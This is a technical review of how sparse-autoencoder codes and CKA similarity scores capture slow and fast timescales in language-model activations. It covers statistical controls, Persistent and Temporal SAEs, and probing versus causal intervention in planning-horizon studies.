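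A code for position alone can also score well. Earlier studies had found that even untrained language models predict brain activity surprisingly well, which suggested that their architecture resembles the brain. Feghhi and colleagues found that, in the short passages, an untrained GPT-2 XL added no predictive power beyond a sentence's length and its place in the passage.

### Choosing a control

A good control keeps the property that might be inflating the score but removes the link to the text. No single control does this for all the artificial codes.

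| Control | What it keeps | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations as an extra row | Everything | The activations have the same slow or fast lean as the code |
| Shuffled tokens | Effective dimensions | Tokens resemble mainly themselves |
| Circular shifts | Smoothness | Any equally smooth code would score as high |
| Randomized phases | The energy of each wave | Any code with the same frequencies would score as high |
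| Codes from another text | Smoothness and position | The score doesn't depend on this text |
| SAE codes averaged over recent tokens | The text's own features | Averaging alone gives the same score |

Shuffling works for the one-hot code, whose kernel matrix stays the same in any order. It fails for smooth codes because it destroys their smoothness. The code made of ten slow time courses scores 1 with an evenly spread slow part, but averages 0.10 after shuffling. A researcher who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the original was far above chance.

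*A Kernel Independence Test for Random Processes* (Chwialkowski and Gretton, 2014) studies this failure for HSIC and proves that the chance distribution of HSIC depends on the autocorrelations of both signals, multiplied together at each distance and added up. If one signal has no autocorrelation, every product is zero and shuffling gives the right threshold. Shuffling is therefore a fair control for a code that changes independently from token to token, but not for the predictive code. In tests on unrelated signals of 1,200 steps, shuffling produced more false positives as autocorrelation increased.

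Their alternative is to shift one signal in time and move the values that fall off the end back to the start. This kept false positives at the intended 5 percent. They also tested it on exchange rates, checking 31 delays for relationships that a simple model had missed. Apart from one clear case, shuffling flagged four delays, while shifting flagged two, about as many as expected by chance.

Circular shifts give the correct answer for the averaged one-hot code. In this code, the similarity between two tokens depends only on the distance between them, so every shift leaves the table of similarities unchanged and produces the same score.

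However, Harris found many false positives with circular shifts. This is compatible with Chwialkowski and Gretton's result, which assumes that a signal's statistics stay the same over time and that its values soon stop depending on earlier ones. Harris's drifts lasted for much of the recording, and joining the end to the start created a jump that the real data didn't have. If two unrelated features both rise steadily through a text, their score is 1, but the average over all circular shifts is only 0.20, so the match looks genuine.

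A 100-token story is more like Harris's recordings. Its slowest wave lasts as long as the story, and shifting that wave by half its length turns it upside down, which doesn't change its CKA score. One story provides few distinct shifts, so it helps to shift many stories by different random amounts and compare the average scores. Shifting the filtered slow part instead of the code also avoids an artificial jump where the end joins the start, because the Fourier filter has already made the two ends match.

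Harris recommends a linear shift, which cuts off the ends instead of joining them. It compares the middle of one signal with equally long stretches of the other that start earlier or later. For the two rising features, every stretch scores 1, so the real alignment scores no higher than the others. With 19 shifts in each direction, this test gave false positives in less than 3 percent of Harris's simulations and detected a real relationship in 89 to 100 percent. The test requires one of the signals to have stable statistics over time. It also shortens the data, and 19 shifts each way would leave only 62 tokens of a 100-token story.

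Phase randomization keeps the energy of each wave but shifts its peaks randomly. All features must get the same random changes, or their correlations with one another are lost. Phase randomization also produced many false positives in Harris's simulations, because it forces the end of a signal to meet its start and spreads the energy of the resulting jump over the whole recording. Applying it to the filtered slow part avoids that problem but still breaks up a steady trend, so, like circular shifts, it can miss a match that comes from position alone.

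*A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) offers another way to set the threshold and notes that nobody had proved that circular shifts reliably detect real relationships as the data grow. For long texts with stable statistics, *Resampling-free Inference for Time Series via RKHS Embedding* (2026) proposes a test that needs no resampling. It reports that some earlier methods, which resample whole blocks of a series, are slow and sensitive to block length.

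For short stories, the most convincing control compares each story's activations with the codes of other stories, cut to the same length before filtering. Harris calls the equivalent method session permutation and advises using at least five recordings, since five give 120 possible pairings. The other stories' codes are just as smooth, and they still match the activations in any feature that depends only on position. If the predictive code scored 0.75 with its own story and 0.70 with others, only the 0.05 difference would depend on the text.

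Peer Community In's *Can a mouse understand the crypto market?* reports that session permutation and linear shifts both reduced the number of mouse neurons that seemed to follow cryptocurrency prices to an acceptable level. *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) takes a similar approach with HSIC. It treats each whole series as one input, so the kernel matrix has one row per series instead of one per time step, and then shuffles the series.

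Comparing against mismatched texts can still mislead if the collection mixes genres. If half the texts are dialogues and half are news reports, a code that recognizes only the genre will match its own text better than most others. Swapping codes only within each genre prevents this.

Even a code that passes this test may do no more than average the features of a standard SAE. One can check by averaging each SAE feature over the last 10 or 20 tokens and computing the slow and fast scores again. Lubana and colleagues' table doesn't include this comparison. If the averaged SAE codes also scored about 0.75 with the slow part, that score would be no reason to prefer the predictive code.

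The same paper applies another control to the autocorrelation of activations, but not to the CKA scores. It replaces each similarity between two tokens with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. Doing this to the predictive code's kernel matrix would preserve its smoothness exactly and remove any trace of particular events. Comparing the CKA score before and after would show how much those events contribute to it.

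## Learning a timescale for each feature

A CKA score describes a whole code, so an analyst can't use it to identify which of an SAE's thousands of features follow an event and which follow the current word, even if the code has a reliable score of 0.35 with the slow part. The analyst could instead score the features one at a time, or train a dictionary in which every feature has its own rate of decay.

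### One feature against a target

Kornblith and colleagues' eigenvalue formula becomes simpler when one side is a single feature. Let u be the centered feature scaled to length 1, and let μⱼ and vⱼ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the target's centered kernel matrix. The feature's own eigenvalue cancels, leaving

CKA = Σⱼ μⱼ (u·vⱼ)² / √(Σⱼ μⱼ²).

The squared dot products add up to at most 1, so the numerator can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, μ₁. One feature's score is therefore at most

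μ₁ / √(Σⱼ μⱼ²),

the target's largest eigenvalue divided by its Frobenius norm. If the target's variance is spread evenly over ten directions, this ceiling is 1/√10, or 0.32. A score of 0.3 would look weak for a whole code, but for a single feature it is close to the maximum.

When the variance is uneven, the score mostly depends on whether a feature follows the target's largest direction. For example, suppose the target is the slow part of a 100-token text, made up of five waves whose energy falls with the square of their frequency. A feature that follows the slowest wave gets the highest possible score, 0.68. A feature that follows the fifth wave, with a period of 20 tokens, scores 0.03, although it also lies entirely within the slow part. A feature with random values at every token would score 0.02 on average.

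The scores of single features also don't add up to the score of the set. A code's kernel matrix is the sum of its features' kernel matrices, so the numerators add up, but the norms in the denominator don't. Working this through gives

CKA(code) = √d × (average score of its features),

where d is the code's effective dimension and each feature counts in proportion to its variance. Ten features that follow the ten slow time courses each score 0.32 with an evenly spread slow part. Together they score √10 × 0.32, which is 1. Ten copies of one time course have the same single scores, but their effective dimension is 1, so together they still score 0.32.

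Cortes and colleagues dealt with the same problem when combining kernels. Their simpler method weights each kernel by its own score with the target, ignoring overlap between kernels. Their more accurate method chooses all the weights together to maximize the score of the sum. Suppose a target has two equal, uncorrelated slow directions, and a code has two copies of the first and one of the second. With equal weights, the code scores 0.95. Joint weighting halves the weight of each copy and raises the score to 1. Applying joint weighting to a dictionary would show which features add to the match, although it couldn't identify which of two identical copies was responsible.

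### The slow share of a feature's variance

If the question is only how quickly a feature changes, there is a simpler measure that needs no target. Subtract the feature's mean, filter it, and divide the energy of the slow part by the total:

slow share = ‖x_slow‖² / ‖x‖².

Every purely slow feature has a slow share of 1, whichever wave it follows, and the mixed feature from the four-token example has 0.8. With a cut-off of 20 tokens, a feature that is active on one token of a 100-token text has a slow share of 0.10, because ten of the 99 possible time courses are slow. The baseline for a slow share is therefore 0.10 rather than zero.

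The measure fails for features that activate only occasionally while the text is on their topic. Suppose the first half of a 100-token text is about a flood, and a flood feature is active only on every tenth token of that half. Its activation always indicates the topic, yet its slow share is only 0.05. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that features for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions like this instead of varying smoothly. The paper's method avoids the problem by training on activations averaged over a whole span of text.

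### How long a signal lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence in a way that doesn't require a feature to stay active. Each SAE feature has a direction in the space of activations. Let p be the dot product of a token's activations with that direction, scaled to length 1. The persistence of the feature after τ tokens is

R(τ) = (mean of p at τ tokens after an activation − overall mean of p) / (mean of p at an activation − overall mean of p).

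If p averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature is active, and 3 ten tokens later, R(10) is 0.5. A value of 0 means the signal has returned to its usual level.

They computed R for standard SAEs trained on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using documents from the Pile, a large collection of English text. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, which preserves the word order within each sentence but removes any topic that runs through a document.

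The median R was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens in real documents, but fell to about zero much sooner in the control. It declined roughly as a power law in the distance τ, with an exponent of −0.32 in real documents and about −0.9 in the control. By these fits, each doubling of the distance leaves about 80 percent of R in real documents but only 54 percent in the control.

Part of the signal along a feature's direction therefore depends on the document as a whole. The control can't show whether the model carries the signal forward or the text renews it. An article about a flood keeps using words like "water" and "rescue", and joining unrelated sentences removes both the model's memory of the topic and these related words.

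Luo and colleagues also tested whether a feature's past values help reconstruct later activations. They added each feature's value from some tokens earlier to an SAE's reconstruction, with one learned weight per feature. In Pythia, the previous token's values removed up to 0.89 percent of the remaining error, and values from 32 tokens earlier removed up to 0.22 percent. In Gemma, the gain was about 0.40 percent for the previous token and almost nothing at 16 tokens. Values from unrelated text didn't help. The effect is real but small, so training an SAE for reconstruction only weakly favors retaining past values.

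### A decay rate for every feature

A Persistent SAE gives each feature a memory. An ordinary encoder first computes a sparse value a(t) for the current token. The feature then updates its state,

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t),

and the decoder reconstructs the activations from the states instead of the sparse values. Each feature has its own λ, which training adjusts along with the encoder and decoder. (This λ is unrelated to the eigenvalues in earlier formulas.) Nobody decides in advance which features should be slow.

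The state is a weighted average of all the feature's values so far, with older values counting less. If a feature with λ = 0.9 is active once, with a value of 10, its state rises to 1 and then falls by 10% at every token. Half of the state is left after ln(0.5)/ln(λ) tokens. Luo and colleagues cap λ at 0.999, which gives a half-life of 693 tokens.

The decay rate also has a direct connection to the slow share. If a feature's sparse values are independent from token to token, the slow share of its state in a long text, with a cut-off of 20 tokens, is

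(2/π) · arctan( tan(π/20) · (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) ).

| λ | Half-life in tokens | Slow share of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.4 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 98% |

Most of the learned timescales are very short. In Pythia-160M, the median λ is about 0.14 and the 95th percentile about 0.45, so at least 95 percent of features lose more than half of their state at every token. These figures barely changed with different starting values for λ. Training on sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15. A single λ shared by all features settled at about 0.04.

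Larger models tend to have slower features. The median rises from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.34 in Pythia-12B, and across ten models its rank correlation with model size is 0.93. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote more features to long contexts, but they haven't tested this.

Even the slow features have short half-lives compared with how long a text stays on one topic. The five slow examples from Gemma have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, which gives half-lives of about three to eight tokens. One of them responds to cosmology and another to ethnic conflict. With a half-life of eight tokens, an activation has practically vanished after 200 tokens, so a feature can follow a long article only if the text or the model keeps reactivating it. The half-life measures how far back the code averages over tokens, but the information may last much longer in the language model.

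(The slow examples from Pythia are harder to place. They supposedly come from the slowest 1 percent of features, but three of the five have a λ below 0.39, which is under the reported 95th percentile.)

### Reconstruction, smoothness and explanations

Luo and colleagues compared Persistent SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, T-SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which contain a smaller dictionary that must also reconstruct the activations by itself. Every dictionary had 16,384 features. For Persistent SAEs, "slow" means the 1 percent of features with the highest λ, and "fast" means the half with the lowest λ. The table gives the results for Gemma. A jump is a feature's largest change between neighboring tokens in a text, divided by the change in the model's activations between the same two tokens.

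| Method | Variance explained | Average jump, all | Slow group | Fast group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.14 | | |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.72 | 0.15 | | |
| T-SAE | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Adding memory doesn't make the reconstruction worse, but the decoder uses many more features. About 560 have a nonzero state at a typical token, compared with about 20 active features in a standard SAE. Most of the extra states contribute little, since the Persistent SAE still explained 69% of the variance when the decoder could use only the 20 largest states, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62% with the same training budget, even though it has an attention layer with about a billion parameters and a Persistent SAE has only one extra parameter per feature.

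Luo and colleagues point out that the slow features are smooth partly because the update multiplies every new value by 1 − λ. Before averaging, the same features have an average jump of 0.26, more than those of any standard SAE. Unlike the slow share, the jump also depends on the size of a feature's values. Halving those values and doubling the feature's decoder vector would halve the jump but leave the reconstruction unchanged.

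The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write a short explanation of each feature and use it to predict when the feature would be active. In Gemma, the explanations scored 0.89 for fast features, 0.79 for slow ones and 0.87 for BatchTopK. Many fast features respond to a fixed string, such as "In" at the start of a sentence. Slow features are more often active on punctuation and conjunctions, which reveal little about the topic. The test used the sparse values, not the states, so it doesn't show how well a person could interpret what a slow feature accumulates.

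### Finding the subject of a text

Luo and colleagues tested what the states contain by joining passages from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, on five subjects, including astronomy and European history. They trained a linear probe to predict the subject at every token and scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The test passages came from documents the probe hadn't seen, so it couldn't succeed just by recognizing the neighbors of its training tokens, as happened in the brain studies that held out random sentences.

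They also tested a much simpler method, which takes a trained BatchTopK SAE and averages its features over time with the same update rule. Some versions used one fixed λ for all features, and another learned a separate λ for each feature while keeping the encoder fixed. The table gives the results for Gemma, with a new decoder fitted to each averaged code.

| Code | Order of features | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
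|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| averaged, λ = 0.5 | random | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| averaged, λ = 0.9 | random | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| averaged, λ = 0.99 | random | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| averaged, learned λ | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

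The slowest 1 percent of a Persistent SAE's features identify the subject almost as well as all of its features do. Choosing features by λ, which requires no labels, works nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels. This is the best evidence that the learned decay rates are meaningful.

The Persistent SAE doesn't beat every simpler method in every column, although Luo and colleagues conclude that it outperforms them all. With all features available, averaging an ordinary SAE's features with λ = 0.9 gave an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. Averaging also did better on a random 1 percent of features. It works better if the only aim is to read off the subject, but it ruins the reconstruction. The Persistent SAE reconstructs well and concentrates the subject in a few features that are easy to find. Ranking the averaged features by R or slow share might narrow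 this advantage.

The version with learned decay rates and a fixed encoder failed, as its slowest features were hardly better than random ones. The encoder had learned features for single tokens, and adding memory afterwards did not turn them into subject features. A decay rate therefore depends on the particular trained dictionary as well as the language model.

Averaging also accounts for most of the contrast between subjects within a text. Luo and colleagues took a text made of one sentence on each of four subjects and compared the similarity of tokens within a sentence to that of tokens in different sentences. The difference was 0.57 for the slow features' states but only 0.03 for their sparse values. As with the event blocks in Temporal Feature Analysis, some of this difference must come from the distance between tokens.

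Slow features may also have practical uses. In a case study on prompt injection, where text from an outside source contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, slow features retained signs of the attack longer than fast features did.

### Choosing the slow features in advance

T-SAE, the method in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for high-level features before training begins. As in a Matryoshka SAE, these features must reconstruct the activations as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80 percent add what is missing. A further term in the training objective encourages the high-level code z to stay similar from one token to the next:

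−log( exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zⱼ)) ).

Here s is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the previous token and tokens from the other examples in the training batch. The full objective adds the same term with the roles of the two tokens reversed. A code that never changed would be perfectly smooth, but it would do badly on this term because it would be as similar to the other examples as to the previous token. The objective therefore rewards features that identify a text by something that stays the same throughout it, such as its topic or its author's style.

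On Gemma, T-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs, explaining 0.75 of the variance compared with 0.76 for BatchTopK. Probes identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, more accurately from T-SAE codes than from standard SAE codes, and lost little or no accuracy in identifying parts of speech. Increasing a high-level feature's value changed the topic of the model's output with less damage to its coherence, as graded by another language model on 30 features.

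The high-level features are smoother than the rest, but how much smoother depends on the measure. One measure divides each feature's energy at periods shorter than four tokens by its energy at longer periods. This ratio would be about 1 for a feature active on a single token. It averages 0.75 for the high-level features and nearly the same, 0.77, for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE. Another measure divides each feature's variance by its variance after averaging over eight tokens, which would give about 8 for independent values. This ratio is 3.2 for the high-level features, 5.9 for the Matryoshka group and 8.2 for the low-level features. The training objective seems to matter more at periods longer than a few tokens.

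The researchers also varied the design on Pythia-160M. The table shows how probe accuracy changed, using the five most useful features for each label.

| Change to the T-SAE | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% of features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Compare with a random recent token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
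| Penalize squared changes instead | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The size of the high-level group affects what the features represent, but the method provides no way to determine the right size. The paper notes that a single division into high and low can't separate sentences from paragraphs or whole books, and proposes trying several levels. Later work has mostly kept the original choice of reserving a fifth of the dictionary for the high-level group. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for example, does so when it trains T-SAEs for comparison.

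Assigning features to a slow group doesn't guarantee that they will be slow. When Luo and colleagues trained their own T-SAEs, the results for Gemma matched the original ones, with average jumps of 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. For Pythia, the high-level features had a larger average jump than the low-level ones (0.18 and 0.11), whereas *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reported 0.09 and 0.17. Luo and colleagues also found that R didn't clearly separate the two groups, whereas in Persistent SAEs, features with a higher λ had a higher median R at every distance.

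### Decay rates and group scores

Learned decay rates give information about individual features that a group's CKA score cannot. They show whether a few features or thousands have long timescales, and an analyst can rank the features and examine the slowest first, without choosing a cut-off between slow and fast. Since the state uses only the current and earlier tokens, it can't contain information from later ones, unlike activations filtered over a whole text.

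However, a feature that changes slowly can have a low λ. Suppose a feature is 0 throughout the first half of a 100-token text and 1 throughout the second. Its slow share is 0.93, but a memory wouldn't help because its current value is always correct. With λ = 0.9, its state would still be only about halfway to 1 seven tokens after the switch, so training for reconstruction would favor a λ near 0. Ranking features by λ would put this perfect topic feature among the fast ones. Conversely, the flood feature that is active on every tenth token has a low slow share but could benefit from a high λ, since a λ of 0.9 preserves about a third of its state until the next activation.

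Decay rates also don't show how features are related. Ten features with λ = 0.9 could be copies of each other or follow ten different events. Luo and colleagues found that features that tend to be active near each other often group by topic, such as sports or clinical studies. When a new document continued the previous one's topic, the features usually active near a given feature were more active for up to 256 tokens than when the topic changed. The effect on the feature itself was smaller. So some information about the topic is in combinations of features, which a list of decay rates leaves out. A CKA score can show whether a group of features jointly matches the slow part of the activations.

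The two methods could be combined by computing the CKA score between the slow part and the states of the 164 slowest features. Random groups of 164 features and states from other texts would serve as controls. Computing the score for the same features' sparse values would show how much of the match was there before averaging.

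## Short and long planning horizons in prompts

Researchers have also used CKA to study a different kind of timescale, the planning horizon of a prompt. A sentence about repairing a bridge today and one about repairing it in fifty years can have the same topic and change equally quickly from word to word. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) compares the activations that seven language models compute for the two sentences in such pairs.

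### Pairs of prompts

Gupta and Shenk used the language model Qwen3-32B to write scenarios in five areas, including personal finance and software engineering. Each scenario has a short-horizon and a long-horizon version. In the explicit prompts, the two versions differ only in a time phrase. For example, "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings" ends with "this afternoon" or "in five years". The implicit prompts contain no time words. "The household is" continues with "covering seasonal utility costs" or "developing a tax-optimized estate plan", so the horizon is clear only to someone who knows roughly how long each activity takes. After removing duplicates, they had 7,469 explicit and 6,397 implicit pairs.

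Gupta and Shenk tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, plus Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-12B. At each layer, they kept only the activations for the last token, which in the explicit prompts is always a period. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. Keeping one token also gives one row per prompt, regardless of its length. They put the short-horizon versions in one matrix and the long-horizon versions in another, in the same order, and computed linear CKA between the two.

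### What the rows have in common

This comparison differs from the one between learned codes and filtered activations in almost every respect:

| | Slow and fast activations | Short and long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| One row | A token | A prompt |
| First matrix | A code's features | Activations for the short versions |
| Second matrix | Filtered activations | Activations for the long versions, same layer |
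| Shared by matching rows | The token | The scenario |
| Meaning of "time" | Position in the text | The future that the prompt describes |

Kornblith and colleagues defined CKA for two representations of the same inputs. Gupta and Shenk instead used one representation and two sets of inputs. This can work if the inputs in each matched pair share something that could give their activations a similar pattern of similarity to the others in their set. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same design with chemistry exam questions in several languages. There, a high score means the model represents the same concepts similarly in each language.

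A high CKA score between short and long prompts means that scenarios with similar activations in their short versions also have similar activations in their long versions. The score can be high even if the model distinguishes the two horizons. Suppose the phrase giving the long horizon raised one feature by the same large amount in every scenario and changed nothing else. That feature would perfectly separate the short prompts from the long ones, but centering would remove the difference, so the CKA score would be 1.

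A low score means the two versions arrange the scenarios differently. The horizon might cause this, for example if two investments look alike over a week but not over a decade. Any other difference in wording could also lower the score.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used shuffled rows as a control in comparing language models each trained on a single language. With translated sentences in matching rows, the average linear CKA between the models' last layers was 0.78. It fell to 0.17 when they shuffled one model's rows. Gupta and Shenk report no such control for their CKA scores.

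### How the scores change with depth

For explicit prompts, the score starts low, peaks in the middle third of the network and then declines. For implicit prompts, it starts high, drops, and settles at a moderate level. Gupta and Shenk plot these scores without tabulating them, and they describe the last layers inconsistently. In the text, they report a sudden decline in the Qwen3 family and attribute it to the model's focus on predicting the next token. In the caption to the same plots, they say the explicit scores rise again.

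The paper concludes that the models at first process explicit and implicit prompts differently and later represent them more alike. The CKA scores can't establish this, because each curve compares short with long prompts of one kind. The two curves can reach the same height even if the models' representations of explicit and implicit prompts have nothing in common. CKA can't compare the two kinds directly either, because it needs rows that correspond, and Qwen3-32B wrote the two sets of prompts separately.

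Linear probes provide clearer evidence that the models represent the horizon. In every model, a probe on the best layer distinguished short-horizon from long-horizon prompts with 98.8 to 99.5 percent accuracy. That layer came earlier for explicit prompts (4 to 33 percent of the way through the network) than for implicit ones (31 to 58 percent). Averaged over all layers, the probes beat controls with shuffled labels by 47.5 to 49.2 percentage points; the largest possible gain over guessing was 50. Probes can therefore detect the horizon at nearly every depth, while the CKA score rises and falls.

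Gupta and Shenk also tested ten horizons, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". They averaged the activations for each horizon and measured the averages along the probe's direction. The logarithm of the number of days explained 90.5 to 95.4 percent of the variation, depending on the model. They conclude that models represent the horizon on a logarithmic scale, much as people perceive brightness or weight. However, the ten horizons are almost evenly spaced on that scale, so numbering them from 1 to 10 gives values that have a correlation of 0.995 with the logarithm. The logarithmic fit was better than the numbered one by only 2.6 to 4.8 points on AIC, a standard score for comparing fits, and Gupta and Shenk treat differences of up to 6 as inconclusive.

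### Wording, templates and length

The choice of time phrases could produce the rise in the explicit scores. There are seven short phrases and six long ones. If Qwen3-32B chose them independently, scenarios that share a short phrase will often have different long phrases, which lowers the score. Suppose the scenario accounts for half of the variance, spread evenly over 50 directions, and the phrases account for the other half, spread evenly over the six directions the short phrases can fill and the five the long ones can. The score is then 0.10. If the scenario's share grows to nine tenths, the score rises to 0.90.

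Such a shift could easily happen between early and middle layers. About half of the explicit prompts have the time phrase right before the final period, so if early layers mostly bring in nearby words, the period's activations will at first reflect the phrase more than the scenario. The score would then rise as later layers bring in the rest of the sentence. A good test would compare two short-horizon versions of the same scenario, one with "today" and one with "this morning". If this pair scored as low as the pair with "today" and "in a decade", the difference in horizon would not explain the low score.

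Other features of the prompts raise the score. The time phrase is in the same position, at the start or at the end, in 82.7 percent of explicit pairs. Activations that reflected only this position would score about 0.43. Before duplicates were removed, the 7,064 implicit prompts had only 711 different openings, and 584 of them started with "The individual is". Both versions of a scenario nearly always share an opening, so activations that reflected only the opening would score close to 1. This could explain why the implicit scores start high.

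Gupta and Shenk kept the two versions similar in length, with averages of 10.3 and 11.3 words for explicit prompts and 8.0 and 8.4 for implicit ones. This makes it hard for a probe to use length to predict the horizon. But length can still affect CKA, because a scenario that needs a long sentence in one version usually needs one in the other, which gives the two matrices a shared pattern.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show how much similar inputs can raise a CKA score. They scrambled the weights of two image classifiers with random noise, and the first layers of the two still had a CKA score of 0.99. The first layers of a trained classifier and a version of it with further training scored only 0.95. Images that look alike produce similar activations in almost any early layer, whatever the network has learned.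 To correct for this, they computed a kernel matrix from the images and subtracted the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's kernel matrix. The scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

One could do the same with a table that marks which prompts share an opening or a phrase position. A simpler check is to shuffle the long versions only among prompts with the same opening, phrase position and subject area. If the score stayed the same, it would reflect the template and not the individual scenarios.

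Having too few prompts is less of a problem. The paper uses the biased estimate, and the models have 2,048 to 5,120 activations per token. If those activations were independent random numbers, the expected score would be 0.22 to 0.41 with the explicit prompts and 0.24 to 0.44 with the implicit ones. Real activations have a much lower effective dimension, and at an effective dimension of 100, shuffled explicit pairs would average about 0.01.

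Gupta and Shenk report effective dimensions close to 1 in the middle layers of most models. They don't mention centering the activations first, so the mean activation may partly explain the low values. If the effective dimension stays close to 1 after centering, a single direction largely determines the CKA score. Some period tokens have massive activations, so it would be worth recomputing the scores without the prompts that have the largest activations.

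### Heads that represent the horizon and heads that control it

Each attention layer has several heads, which separately select information from earlier tokens. Gupta and Shenk ranked the heads by how accurately a probe could read the horizon from their output. They also ranked the heads by causal effect, using activation patching. This method replaces a head's output on a short-horizon prompt with its output on a long-horizon one and measures how the model's output changes.

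The ten heads that represent the planning horizon most strongly are mostly not the ten that most control how the model responds to it. With explicit prompts, the two groups shared no heads in six of the seven models and one head in Qwen3-1.7B. With implicit prompts, they shared between zero and three heads.

Gemma has 208 heads and the largest Qwen3 model has 1,600, so two unrelated rankings would usually share at most one head in their top ten. A small overlap therefore doesn't mean that the models use separate heads for the two roles. Across all heads, probe accuracy correlated weakly and positively with causal effect, between 0.04 and 0.31 depending on the model and the measure. A probe on the median head was right 93 to 98 percent of the time, so information about the horizon is available in almost every head, and finding it in one is little evidence of what that head does.

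The causal ranking also has limits. If two heads do the same job, changing one may have no effect because the other compensates. In the Qwen3 models, the rankings from patching heads and from removing them differed more as the models got larger, which would fit with larger models having more backup heads. For Pythia, the result also depends on how large an effect must be for a head to count as causal.

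### What intervention adds

No similarity score can show that a model uses the information it represents. Suppose two networks are identical up to some layer, after which one uses the planning horizon and the other ignores it. Their activations at that layer are the same for every prompt, so their CKA scores and probe accuracies there are also the same. The networks differ only in their later weights, which neither calculation includes. Comparing a later layer has the same limitation, because the calculation still leaves out the weights after that layer.

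*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute different functions with similar representations, and similar functions with different representations. Networks whose outputs are robust to noise in their weights have less freedom, and their representations have to fit the task.

An intervention changes a model's activations and checks whether the output changes. Zhou and colleagues found a rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's. Rotation can't change linear CKA, which averaged 0.71 across language pairs with or without it. They then replaced the German model's activations for a country with the English model's activations for a different country. This made the second country's capital a more likely answer in 85 percent of cases with the rotation, but in fewer than the 50 percent expected by chance without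 it. The intervention thus distinguished activations that the German model could use from ones it couldn't, although their CKA scores were the same.

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) studies how Gemma-2-2B calculates the number of days between two dates. A probe could read the day of the year almost perfectly from an early layer, with an R² of 0.98. But removing the probe's directions from the activations lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, no more than removing random directions did. The researchers then searched for directions that the calculation depends on, and removing four of these lowered accuracy from 42 percent to 0.

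These four directions also overlapped with the predictable part of the activations identified by Temporal Feature Analysis about seven times as much as random directions would, while the probe's directions did not. This is causal evidence that the model uses some of what the predictable part contains, which the CKA scores of Lubana and colleagues couldn't provide. Fadnavis and colleagues also found that removing any single attention head had no effect on the date calculations, but removing the ten most relevant heads together reduced performance by 17.2 percentage points, so testing heads one at a time can miss heads that matter jointly.

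A model can also represent a plan without using it. *Where's the Plan?* reports that probes can detect an upcoming rhyme at the end of the previous line in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Of the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the next line. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where activations in the middle layers affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them.

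The most useful intervention on the planning horizon changes activations along the average difference between long-horizon and short-horizon prompts, which centering removes before CKA. Gupta and Shenk changed a short-horizon prompt's activations only along this direction, to match those of a long-horizon prompt. This affected the output of every model except Llama, where the effect was close to zero for reasons they could not determine. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tested a similar direction on choices between rewards. Adding it to Qwen3-32B's activations shifted the model's choices toward larger, later rewards, and reversing it shifted them toward smaller, sooner ones.
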